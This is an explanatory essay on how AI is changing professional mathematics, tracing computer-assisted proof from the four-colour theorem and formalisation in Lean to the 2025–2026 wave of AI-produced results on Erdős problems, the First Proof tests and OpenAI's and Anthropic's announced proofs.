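# How AI is changing professional mathematics

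## How did mathematicians work before AI could find proofs?

Research mathematicians establish facts about numbers, shapes and more abstract objects by proof, a chain of logical steps that leads from accepted assumptions to a conclusion. Examples, even billions of them, do not count as proof. A conjecture is a precise statement that mathematicians have reason to believe but have not proved. A single counterexample, an example that violates the statement, refutes it. Conjectures make up a large share of open problems, which are precisely stated questions that nobody has answered. Mathematicians also spend much of their time on theory building, which means inventing definitions and general frameworks that connect many results and sometimes make hard questions easy.

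Until recently, mathematicians worked with little equipment. Enayat (2026) wrote in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* that long stretches of uninterrupted time and plenty of paper have usually mattered more for first-rate work in pure mathematics than laboratories or many graduate students. In 2026, AI systems began to solve problems that had been open for decades, and the profession's working habits came into question.

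A language model is a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as code and literature search. A scaffold is the software around the model that selects what the model reads at each step, runs its tools and, in larger systems, divides a problem among many agents and has them criticise one another's attempts. Engineers usually call it a "harness", as does Liu (2026) in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. A proof assistant checks every logical step of a proof written in its own formal language. Lean is the most widely used proof assistant among mathematicians. Formalisation means rewriting ordinary mathematics in such a language.

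### One result, from question to textbook

For most of its history, mathematicians worked on the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture in the ordinary way. The question has roots in the 1960s and goes back to the mathematician Katalin Marton. Ten random numbers added in pairs give about 50 different sums, but the numbers from 1 to 10 give only 17 because so many of the sums coincide. Marton proposed that a set with few sums must have a hidden pattern. The version that four mathematicians eventually proved concerns strings of zeros and ones, which are added place by place without carrying. If a set A of such strings has at most K times as many sums as members, then A can be covered by at most 2K^12 shifted copies of a subgroup (a collection closed under addition) no larger than A. The fixed power of K makes the theorem strong, because earlier methods gave bounds that grew faster than any fixed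 power.

Timothy Gowers, Ben Green and Terence Tao, all leading figures in the area, made progress on the problem in the early 2000s and then got stuck. *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, by the journalist Kevin Hartnett, recounts how Green and Tao returned to it in 2023 with Freddie Manners, a former student of Green's who had developed new techniques from probability theory. They saw that these might combine with older ideas of Gowers's, so they brought him in. By late autumn they had a proof, and on 9 November they posted it as a preprint, a paper made public before journal review.

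Authors usually also present a new proof at seminars, often before they have finished writing it up. Specialists interrupt with questions that reveal which steps need more care. A journal editor then asks one or more experts to referee the paper. Referees work unpaid and usually anonymously, and a long paper can take them a year or more. The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals, published the four authors' paper in 2025.

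Mathematicians continue to work on a result after it is published. *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026), an essay based on a public lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, describes the stages that follow a proof: verification, clear exposition, acceptance by other mathematicians who absorb the result into their own work, and finally what Tao calls canonicalisation. In this last stage, people restate the theorem in its natural generality, replace its first proof with its best one, connect it to neighbouring results and put it into textbooks. Tao considers this the slowest and most valuable stage. He judges success by what a proof enables people to understand, a standard he takes from a 1994 essay by the geometer William Thurston.

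Mathematicians could also disregard a correct proof. In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a high-school teacher, solved a problem of Gauss's about a class of algebraic numbers. Venkatesh recounts in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines* that mathematicians disregarded the proof until after Heegner's death, and found it essentially valid only when others had proved the same result by different means. Readers had some reason for doubt, because Heegner had relied on an older text by Heinrich Weber that contained imprecisions. He was also an outsider, and Venkatesh suspects that Heegner's explicit style of calculation had gone out of fashion.

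### Problems, priority and careers

Mathematicians use hard open problems to decide what to work on. According to Tao, someone develops a technique while working on a problem, other researchers take it up and teach it to their students, textbooks follow, and the theory turns out to apply elsewhere. Success at solving problems was therefore a reasonable sign that mathematics was also meeting its other aims.

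The four-colour problem, for example, dates from 1852, when Francis Guthrie noticed that four colours seemed enough for any flat map if neighbouring countries had to differ, and asked whether this was always so. According to Appel and Haken, who finally answered the question, attempts over the next century produced important results in other areas of mathematics but did not settle it. Percy Heawood, who found the flaw in an early published proof, obtained an elegant upper bound on the number of colours for maps on more complicated surfaces, but worked on the flat-map problem for another sixty years without solving it.

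Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, argues that an obsessive fixation on famous problems is sometimes counterproductive. His example is a 2026 AI solution to a problem about the equations of fluid flow, which he thinks teaches little about real fluids. He argues that a good proof reveals connections and at best supplies a framework for further discoveries, and he illustrates this with the general equation of degree five. Niels Abel proved that no general formula built from ordinary arithmetic and roots can solve it. Évariste Galois then explained which equations do have such formulas by studying the symmetries of their solutions. Klainerman writes that Abel's original proof is all but forgotten, while Galois's framework transformed algebra. He also cites Alexander Grothendieck, who compared his own method to soaking a nut in water until the shell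 gives way under the hand. The story of Abel and Galois supports Klainerman's view of where the lasting value lay. But it also shows that a famous problem can lead to such a framework, since Galois built his theory in answer to the question Abel had settled.

Credit has gone mainly to whoever first gives a complete proof. The reward is partly having a theorem or space named after you, though Enayat notes that mathematicians often argue over whether these names divide credit fairly. Proofs also advance careers. By the age of 24, Tao had proved enough to take his pick of permanent posts. His theorem with Green, that the prime numbers contain evenly spaced runs of any length, contributed to his 2006 Fields Medal, the field's best-known prize. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million-dollar prize for each of seven open problems. Tao points out that most of the profession's institutions,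 including journals, priority conventions, hiring criteria and prizes, are based on the assumption that proofs are scarce. Mathematicians could also lecture on half-finished ideas with some confidence, because a rival in the audience would probably need months to finish them.

### The four-colour proof

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, proved the four-colour theorem, the first major theorem whose proof depended on a computer. Their strategy came from Alfred Kempe, who in 1879 supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them. He showed that every map contains a country with five or fewer neighbours. If one could always remove such a country, colour the smaller map with four colours and then put the country back without needing a fifth, the smallest map needing five colours could not exist. Kempe's argument worked for countries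 with up to four neighbours but failed for those with five.

Appel and Haken replaced Kempe's short list of cases with 1,482 arrangements of countries. They had to show that the list was unavoidable, meaning that every relevant map contains at least one of the arrangements, and that each arrangement was reducible, meaning that it cannot occur in a smallest bad map. For unavoidability, they drew a dot for each country, joined neighbours with lines, and gave a dot with k neighbours a charge of 6 − k. The charges on such a network always add up to 12. They then moved charge between dots by fixed rules that kept the total the same, so some dot had to end up with a positive charge. The rules limit what the surroundings of that dot can look like. Appel and Haken analysed some 10,000 such neighbourhoods by hand. Computers checked reducibility, which took 1,200 hours on three machines. UNH Magazine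 quoted Appel comparing the job to digging the Panama Canal one shovelful at a time.

Liu classes this and other early computer proofs as brute force, in which the machine calculated faster than people but proposed no ideas. In Appel and Haken's slightly different account, their program for distributing charge had begun by 1975 to combine the tricks they had taught it into strategies often cleverer than the ones they would have tried. They later discarded the program and did that part by hand so that they could change the rules as they went.

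The referees checked the hand analysis from the authors' notes, but they checked reducibility by running an independent computer program. Other mathematicians were curious, and Haken spoke to a full room at Yale, according to the blog post *The Four Color Theorem* (2009). Appel recalled that at an early talk in Berkeley, people over forty could not believe a proof by computer, while people under forty could not believe one that contained 700 pages of hand calculation.

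In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the concept of proof had to change to include the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs his argument. On the traditional view, a proof is convincing, people can check all of it, and it can in principle be fully formalised. Nobody can check all of the four-colour proof, because working through the computer's calculations by hand would take longer than a lifetime. Belief in the theorem therefore rests partly on trust in a machine, like a physicist's trust in an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that this was the first theorem mathematicians knew through experience and not by reasoning alone.

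Paul Teller answered that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. In his view, a hidden mistake would mean that the argument was not a proof, but the risk of one does not make it a new kind of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that calculation has an empirical side but said this was not new, since human calculation has one too. Secco and Pereira, borrowing from O. Bradley Bassler, distinguish following every step of a proof from grasping why the steps suffice. A patient reader can grasp why an unavoidable list of reducible arrangements proves the four-color theorem, but no person can check the whole list. In practice, mathematicians took Teller's view, keeping their idea of proof and looking for better ways to check proofs.

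Mathematicians also kept looking for a better proof of the four-colour theorem. A team cut the list of arrangements to 633 in 1997. Six researchers posted another computer proof in March 2026, with 8,202 arrangements and a much faster method of colouring, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026). One of the six, Carsten Thomassen, still wants a proof without a computer and told the magazine that he would never stop thinking about it.

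### Proofs too long for one reader

Length alone could also make a proof hard to check. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Roughly a hundred mathematicians proved it in several hundred papers totaling about 10,000 pages, most of them from the 1950s to the early 1980s. Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the effort, announced in 1983 that it was complete, but one part lacked a full proof until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith supplied it in 2004, in more than 1,200 pages. Mathematicians became used to relying on a theorem whose entire proof perhaps nobody had read. The individual papers were otherwise conventional, with named authors and human referees.

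Referees could not fully check the proof that Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson announced in 1998. It confirmed Johannes Kepler's claim of 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the familiar pyramid of oranges, which fills about 74 per cent of it. The proof combined some 300 pages of text with large computer calculations. The *Annals* appointed twelve referees, who reported after several years that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct but could not certify every calculation. The journal published it in 2005. Hales, unsatisfied, had already begun a project to formalise the whole proof, which he and 21 co-authors finished in 2014.

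Georges Gonthier had by then formally verified the four-colour theorem. He explains in *Formal Proof* that the existing proofs bothered him because they combined text that people could check with code that they could not, and running the same code again does not expose a programmer's mistake. In 2000 he and his colleagues verified part of the 1997 program. They then doubted whether they had correctly stated what the program was supposed to do, and saw no way to resolve this except to formalise the entire theorem, which they did in 2005. Spelling out every step also forced them to find simplifications, which led to some new mathematics. The formal check settled whether the steps followed, but it did not give readers a short explanation of why four colours are enough.

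### Crowds

In January 2009 Gowers used his blog to invite anyone with ideas about a chosen problem to help solve it, an effort he called the Polymath Project. Within months, dozens of mathematicians writing thousands of comments had proved a stronger form of the Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns patterns that must appear in a coloured grid. They published under the name D.H.J. Polymath, and fifteen more projects followed over the next decade. Polymath showed that strangers could do research together in public, but any of them could introduce an error, so a moderator had to check each contribution by hand. According to Hartnett, that bottleneck led Tao to turn to proof assistants.

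Four days after posting the preprint of the Freiman–Ruzsa proof, Tao asked for volunteers to formalise it in Lean. Yaël Dillies, a doctoral student, drew up a plan in 13 sections, and Tao split the argument into lemmas, or intermediate results, of about five lines each, so that a stranger could claim one and finish it quickly. Lean checked the work. The project took about three weeks, and Tao wrote little of the code himself. Johan Commelin, who directs the project behind Lean's main library, thought Tao's fame had helped, and warned that young mathematicians got no recognition for such work when they applied for academic jobs. Tao offered to mention it in letters of reference.

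In September 2024 Tao tried the method on new mathematics with his Equational Theories project. It took 4,694 simple algebraic laws like x + y = y + x and asked which of them imply which others, about 22 million questions in all. Volunteers settled more than 99 per cent of the questions within days using short programs, then turned to older automated provers and their own reasoning for the rest. Language models were not yet much help with research mathematics, and Tao had found that they behaved like overconfident undergraduates. By the end of March 2025 four questions remained. During the project, the volunteers came upon an unfamiliar variant of cohomology, a family of algebraic tools for studying structures. Tao asked John Baez, an expert on cohomology who had remarked that the project seemed "a colossal waste of time", whether anybody had seen the variant before, and Baez said that he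 never had.

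## Which open problems has AI solved, and how fast did this happen?

In July 2025 the best AI systems could solve contest problems for high-school students. Over the next year, AI systems answered minor questions that few people had worked on, then found counterexamples to well-known conjectures, and by the autumn of 2026 they were producing long proofs of central conjectures. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers.

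### From contest problems to research

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for high-school students, by solving five of its six problems. Olympiad problems have known answers, so the scores were weak evidence of research ability. But they led mathematicians who had dismissed the models to try them, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*.

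Ernest Ryu of UCLA tried ChatGPT that October on a question from 1983. Yurii Nesterov had invented a fast way to find the lowest point of a function, which takes longer steps downhill when the previous steps were long, but could not prove that it always settles at the bottom. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs with useful pieces. Ryu checked each one, kept the correct parts and fed them back. He proved a simplified case after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later. He has since joined OpenAI.

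Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve writes computer programs that search for good mathematical constructions, and repeatedly alters the most successful programs. Terence Tao, Javier Gómez-Serrano and two DeepMind mathematicians ran it on 67 problems in the first half of 2025. It slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of them and matched it for 36.

### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős (1913–1996), a Hungarian mathematician, posed thousands of questions, some with cash prizes. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website, which gave anyone with an AI system a long list of precise questions to try. Most of the problems are in number theory, graph theory (the study of networks) and combinatorics (the study of finite arrangements). Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* notes that language models do comparatively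 well in these areas and that the problems vary widely in difficulty.

The first claims that AI had solved open Erdős problems were wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but the model had only found solutions that others had already published. On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from a language model. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved the problem himself in a 1977 paper.

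On 4 January 2026 Barreto and Price solved problem 728, a question about divisibility, with GPT-5.2 Pro, and this time nobody found an earlier answer. They had noticed that the model made little progress if they told it a problem was open, so they wrote prompts that made the problem seem easier. Price, who has no mathematics degree, would then ask a fresh copy of the chatbot to criticise the proof, repeating this until it found no more faults. For problem 728 Barreto also used Aristotle, a tool from the start-up Harmonic, to check the logic.

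Price's most notable result, in April, was a solution to Problem 1196, which concerns primitive sets. These are collections of whole numbers, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}, in which no number divides another. Specialists had begun by translating the question into probability theory. ChatGPT worked on it in its original form, and Tao saw that the solution implicitly connected whole numbers with probability, according to *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026). Daniel Litt, a Toronto mathematician who had not been impressed by the earlier Erdős results, called this one "reasonably interesting".

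Such successes were rare. In January a Google DeepMind team reported that its agent Aletheia had worked through 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. It solved four, or about 0.6 per cent, and found forgotten solutions to nine more. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that the total of 13 is not a success rate, because it mixes proofs with literature searches and because nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open. In May a second DeepMind team reported solving 9 out of 353, or about 2.5 per cent, for a few hundred dollars per problem.

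### First Proof

Companies usually announce their successes but not their failures, and the answer to a problem may have been in a model's training data. Eleven mathematicians started a project called First Proof to test AI systems in a way that avoids both issues. In February 2026 they published ten questions from their own research. They had proved each answer in about five pages or less, but had never posted the proofs or presented them in a talk. They put encrypted answers online and gave everyone a week to try the questions.

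Most of the questions in *First Proof* were lemmas from larger papers, with the definitions already in place. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) stress that they tested only the last and most clearly specified stage of research, which excludes choosing questions and building theories.

In First Proof's own trials, the best public models solved two of the ten problems. During the week, people outside the large AI companies built scaffolds and solved one more. OpenAI appeared to have five right and Google six, and between them the two companies at least partly solved eight, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. The companies may have had better models or scaffolds, or undisclosed help from mathematicians. Google said no human had intervened, but First Proof could not verify this. Litt complained that the models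 had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

First Proof ran the systems itself in its second round, and Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) published the results in June in *First Proof Second Batch*. Entrants had to use publicly available models, and each system had 24 hours and no human help. The four entrants were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own and three scaffolds from university teams. Thirty mathematicians refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had produced which. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning corrections the referee trusted an expert to make without a further check. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a passing solution.

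The systems did best when something similar had already been published. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had recently settled an old question about how short a strip of paper can be, relative to its width, and still be twisted and joined at the ends to make a Möbius band. He contributed a variant of the question to First Proof and wrote in advance that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his published proof, and two of them reused even his labels without citing his paper.

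One system impressed the referees with a new approach to a problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation, but none made substantial progress on a metric geometry problem from Larry Guth of MIT. Referees often found that solutions covered the routine steps in meticulous detail but skipped the hardest one, sometimes citing "standard arguments".

First Proof (2026) repeated the exercise in October with longer proofs (up to 12 pages) and negative marks for wrong answers. ProofCouncil, a scaffold from a team based mainly in Zurich, got nine of ten right, up from seven in June. OpenAI's newest model on its own got seven, up from five, and the cost for all ten problems fell from $117 to $36. These comparisons are rough because the two sets of problems were different. Between them, the systems solved all ten problems, though one based on Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, solved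 none.

### The unit distance problem

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased internal model had disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface.

A row of n evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs that are one unit apart. A square grid gives almost 2n, because most points have four neighbours one step away. Shrinking the grid so that some longer distance becomes the unit gives more. If five steps count as one unit, most points in a large grid have twelve points one unit away. Four are five steps away along a row or column, and eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other. Erdős matched the distance to the size of the grid and obtained about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a fixed number. The extra exponent, c/log log n, shrinks very slowly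 towards zero as n grows.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for every ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. He could prove only a much weaker limit of about n^(3/2), which Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered to n^(4/3) in 1984.

The model proved that, for some δ > 0 that does not depend on n, there are infinitely many n for which some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1+δ) pairs unit distance apart. Its construction generalises the grid, whose points correspond to the complex numbers a + bi with a and b whole. Larger number systems have their own versions of whole numbers, and projecting part of such a system onto the plane can produce many more unit distances. But these whole numbers usually become more thinly spread as the system grows, which cancels the gain. The model avoided this by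 using work by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich from 1964, which gives an infinite tower of ever larger systems in which the spread stays bounded.

Mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture, and nobody had successfully applied this branch of number theory to it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Johnson (2026), in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, that the company had not tuned the model for mathematics and that the model found the solution without human input. Gowers wrote that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation".

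Gowers was one of nine mathematicians who checked the proof for OpenAI. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter and somewhat more general version. Will Sawin, another of the nine, then worked out an explicit figure of n^1.014114 pairs, up to a constant factor. Senger (2026) reported this on 27 May in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*. The improvement over n is tiny for ordinary values of n, since n^0.014114 reaches 10 only when n is about 10^71. The best possible exponent is still unknown, but it lies between 1.014114 and 4/3.

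Four mathematicians, including Bloom, soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, the sum-product conjecture, which holds that a set of numbers must have either many different sums or many different products. Their counterexample uses real numbers, and the question for whole numbers remains open. Alpöge wrote a one-page disproof of a sharper form of the unit distance conjecture, which holds that for some fixed C the number of unit-distance pairs among n points is at most n^(1 + C/log log n) for all large enough n. His disproof avoids the Golod–Shafarevich tower, but it proves less than OpenAI's because it gives no fixed δ. On 11 June three AI systems formalised Alpöge's disproof in Lean in one working day, according to *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*.

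### The Jacobian conjecture and the August results

In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps that send each point to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the output determines the input within a small enough neighbourhood of any point. Keller conjectured that the output then determines the input over the whole space.

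On 19 July Alpöge posted a counterexample in three variables that he had found with Claude Fable 5. The map's determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to the same point, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026). Anyone with algebra software can check this by multiplying out the determinant and substituting the three points, and other people had verified the result by the next morning. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, wanted more than a correct answer, saying "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". The counterexample disproves the conjecture for three or more variables. Liu notes that experts care mostly about two variables, where the question is still open.

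On 1 August OpenAI published results on ten problems, all produced by an internal version of its next model, Astra. It had chosen problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. One result was the existence of a non-sofic group, an algebraic structure that finite permutations cannot approximate. People used the model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then formalised the proofs in Lean. OpenAI said that finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, Willison (2026) took this to be the cost per problem. He noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them.

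People working with Claude produced two more results that month. On 12 August Alpöge and two colleagues announced Hadamard matrices of all twelve sizes below 2,000 for which none was known. A Hadamard matrix is a square array of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Since 2005, the smallest unsolved size had been 668. On 23 August Alpöge posted a 108-page construction of a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, answering a question Heinz Hopf raised in 1947. Boris Alexeev then formalised the construction in Lean.

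### A fixed list of hard problems

In his 2026 lecture, Tao said that announcements of AI solutions tend to leave out the failed attempts, the cost, the amount of human guidance, and how much of the solution was already in the literature. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) designed a test to provide most of this information. Bloom chose 68 of the hardest and most interesting conjectures still open on his site in August 2026, each of which would merit a paper in a high-level journal if solved. Five AI models each had one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300 and no human help, and had to submit a complete proof in Lean.

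GPT-6 Astra, the released version of OpenAI's August model, solved two of the 68 problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, and the other four models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of solving one such problem at roughly $10,000. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had solutions, according to the benchmark's web page (*FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Many of these came from OpenAI's October release of more than 700 AI-written manuscripts on 372 problems. Bloom estimates that before August AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

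### The November proofs

In late November AI systems settled two central questions about the limits of computation. The first, VP versus VNP, dates from the late 1970s and is an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. It can be stated as a question about the permanent of a square table of numbers. To compute the permanent, one multiplies entries chosen one from each row, with no two in the same column, and adds up the products over all possible choices. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of the products. Those signs allow a shortcut, so a computer can calculate the determinant in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of the table's size. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs, with Lean versions, that the permanent has no such shortcut. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson described both proofs in a blog post, *I've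 been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

The second problem is how quickly a computer can multiply two n-by-n matrices, or tables of numbers. The method students learn takes about n^3 steps. Decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. In October OpenAI published an AI-generated method with exponent 9/4, or 2.25, and on 24 November it released a proof that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

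### Which kinds of problem came first

| Date | Problem | System | Human role | Form of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul 2025 | Five of six olympiad problems | OpenAI model; Gemini Deep Think | Graded the answers | Prose |
| Oct 2025 | Convergence of Nesterov's method | ChatGPT | Ryu guided and checked it | Prose |
| Jan 2026 | Erdős 728 | GPT-5.2 Pro, Aristotle | Barreto and Price prompted | Prose, then formal check |
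| Apr 2026 | Erdős 1196 | ChatGPT | Price prompted; experts checked | Prose, then Lean |
| May 2026 | Unit distances | OpenAI internal model | Nine experts checked and simplified | Prose, later Lean |
| Jul 2026 | Jacobian conjecture, three or more variables | Claude Fable 5 | Mathew suggested it; Alpöge ran the model | Explicit formula |
| 1 Aug 2026 | Ten problems | Internal Astra | Helped write the manuscripts | Prose and Lean |
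| 12 Aug 2026 | Twelve Hadamard matrices | Claude | Three researchers led the work | Explicit matrices |
| 23 Aug 2026 | Complex structure on the six-sphere | Internal Claude | Alpöge directed | Prose, then Lean |
| Oct 2026 | October release, 372 problems | OpenAI internal model | Chose the problems | Prose, some with Lean |
| 20 Nov 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | Claude | Alpöge worked with the model | Lean and a short note |
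| 23 Nov 2026 | VP versus VNP | Anthropic and OpenAI models | Companies published AI-written proofs | Prose and Lean |
| 24 Nov 2026 | Exponent of matrix multiplication | OpenAI model | Outsiders re-proved the October method | Prose, exponent in Lean |

Proof length partly explains the order in which AI solved these problems. As late as May 2026, Castelvecchi reported that current models could write proofs of at most three or four pages, although Google's internal models could write longer ones. The early Erdős solutions were therefore short, and most applied known techniques to questions that had attracted little effort.

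Several of the summer's results were constructions. Refuting the Jacobian conjecture or filling a gap in the list of Hadamard matrices requires finding a single object, which a computer can check at once. The unit distance proof also used a construction, though experts had to check the reasoning behind it. By October most results were not constructions. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted counterexamples for only 21 per cent of the problems in the October release. The two complexity proofs in November had to rule out every possible method of calculation, which no single example could do.

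The companies chose most of the problems, however, and seldom listed their failures, so the order also reflects what they decided to try. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of open problems that people claim to have solved with AI, warns that its list is not a definitive count. Ryu's 2025 proof was of a general theorem, not a construction, so the pattern has exceptions even at the start. At the end of October, 51 of Bloom's 68 hard conjectures were still open, and P versus NP was still open in early December.

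## What is industrial problem solving, and how does it differ from a mathematician's own work?

Industrial problem solving means running AI on many open problems at once, with the work divided among machines and people. People who work this way expect most attempts to fail and judge the method by its success rate. A mathematician traditionally works on one problem, or a few, for months or years. In the largest industrial effort so far, OpenAI ran an unreleased model on about 4,000 problems and, on 6 October 2026, published results on 372 of them.

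### Tao's industrial era

Tao has used industrial language since at least October 2024, when he spoke to *The Atlantic* about "industrial-scale mathematics". He said AI would make it much easier for mathematicians to test their own ideas, but would not be a creative partner, at least at first. His Equational Theories project worked this way. Few of its 22 million questions were interesting on their own, and nobody would have gone through them by hand. The volunteers wanted a complete map of which laws imply which, and they measured progress by the percentage of questions they had settled. Hartnett explains that a proof assistant makes this division of labour safe because it checks every piece, whether a stranger or a machine wrote it.

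By June 2026 Tao was speaking of "big mathematics". IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Willison (2026), described this as large, decentralised collaborations in which people claim the creative parts of a task and AI does most of the technical work. OpenAI's ten August results reminded Willison of the idea, but for those results the model did the creative part.

Tao gave a public lecture at Caltech on 9 October, three days after OpenAI's much larger release. He had planned the talk more than a year earlier under the title "Machine Assisted Proof", but changed it considerably because of recent events. *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026) contrasts the historical state of the subject, "Math 1.0", with a present state that he blames on an "excessive emphasis on automated solving of open problems by AI". He wants AI tools to help sustain the mathematical community, and human understanding to keep guiding how people apply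 mathematics to the real world. So Tao expected mathematics to become industrial but did not like the form it was taking.

On 15 October Numberphile, a popular series of mathematics videos, published an interview with Terence Tao called "No More Heroes". McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Tao as saying that mathematics is "moving to an industrial era" and will be done on a much larger scale. Tao contrasted this with the way Andrew Wiles worked for seven years in an attic on Fermat's Last Theorem. Tao found something romantic in that heroic age, and said that exciting new things were becoming possible "but some things are being lost".

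McBurnett writes that physics and biology went through this change generations ago, with collaborations such as ATLAS, a particle-physics experiment with thousands of authors, and the Human Genome Project. The comparison with ATLAS fits Tao's volunteer projects better than OpenAI's release, because ATLAS puts thousands of people to work on one detector and a shared set of questions, whereas OpenAI mostly put a single AI agent on each of thousands of unrelated problems. The genome project is a closer match to the release. It divided human DNA among laboratories and published the sequence long before biologists knew what most of it did. Similarly, mathematicians now have the October manuscripts but do not yet understand most of them.

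### What OpenAI released

On 6 October OpenAI put 722 manuscripts into a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They fall into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), which also reported the figure of about 4,000 problems. There are almost two manuscripts per group, partly because some prove results that others rely on. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts for errors within 24 hours, leaving 719, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

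OpenAI said that most of the results each came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription. Leech and colleagues point out that this is far too little for a swarm of 10,000 agents. So for most problems, the industrial part was the number of separate attempts, not complex organisation within each one.

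The best-known result is an exception. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane, where the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the centre line, at 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin sliver at the edge of the strip, and the sliver narrows higher up. In a 199-page paper, OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The zeros are symmetrical about the centre line, so none has a real part below 1/8 either, and a quarter of the strip is empty.

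As a result, the number of primes below x differs from the predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8). When x is 10^24, the error is at most about 10^21, compared with about 10^12 under the full Riemann hypothesis. The proof combines two existing methods using a new sieve, a way of counting numbers by removing the unwanted ones. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago whom Leech and colleagues quote, called the theorem a strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis six weeks later. OpenAI said that this theorem did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that the proof used far more than three hours of computing.

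Another of the results concerns Hilbert's tenth problem. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method that decides whether any given equation, such as y² = x³ − 2, has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such method exists, but the same question for fractions remained open. They hoped to extend the 1970 answer to fractions by finding a suitable kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers among them, but nobody found one. The model's 62-page proof doesn't need such a formula. The proof holds only if two other new results from the same release are correct, and as of 10 October nobody had confirmed either.

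The release also contains a slightly faster method for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The best methods known before took about n log n steps for a signal of n numbers. The saving is so small that Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, does not expect anyone to use the new method in practice soon, but he thinks people who dwell on this misunderstand how mathematics progresses.

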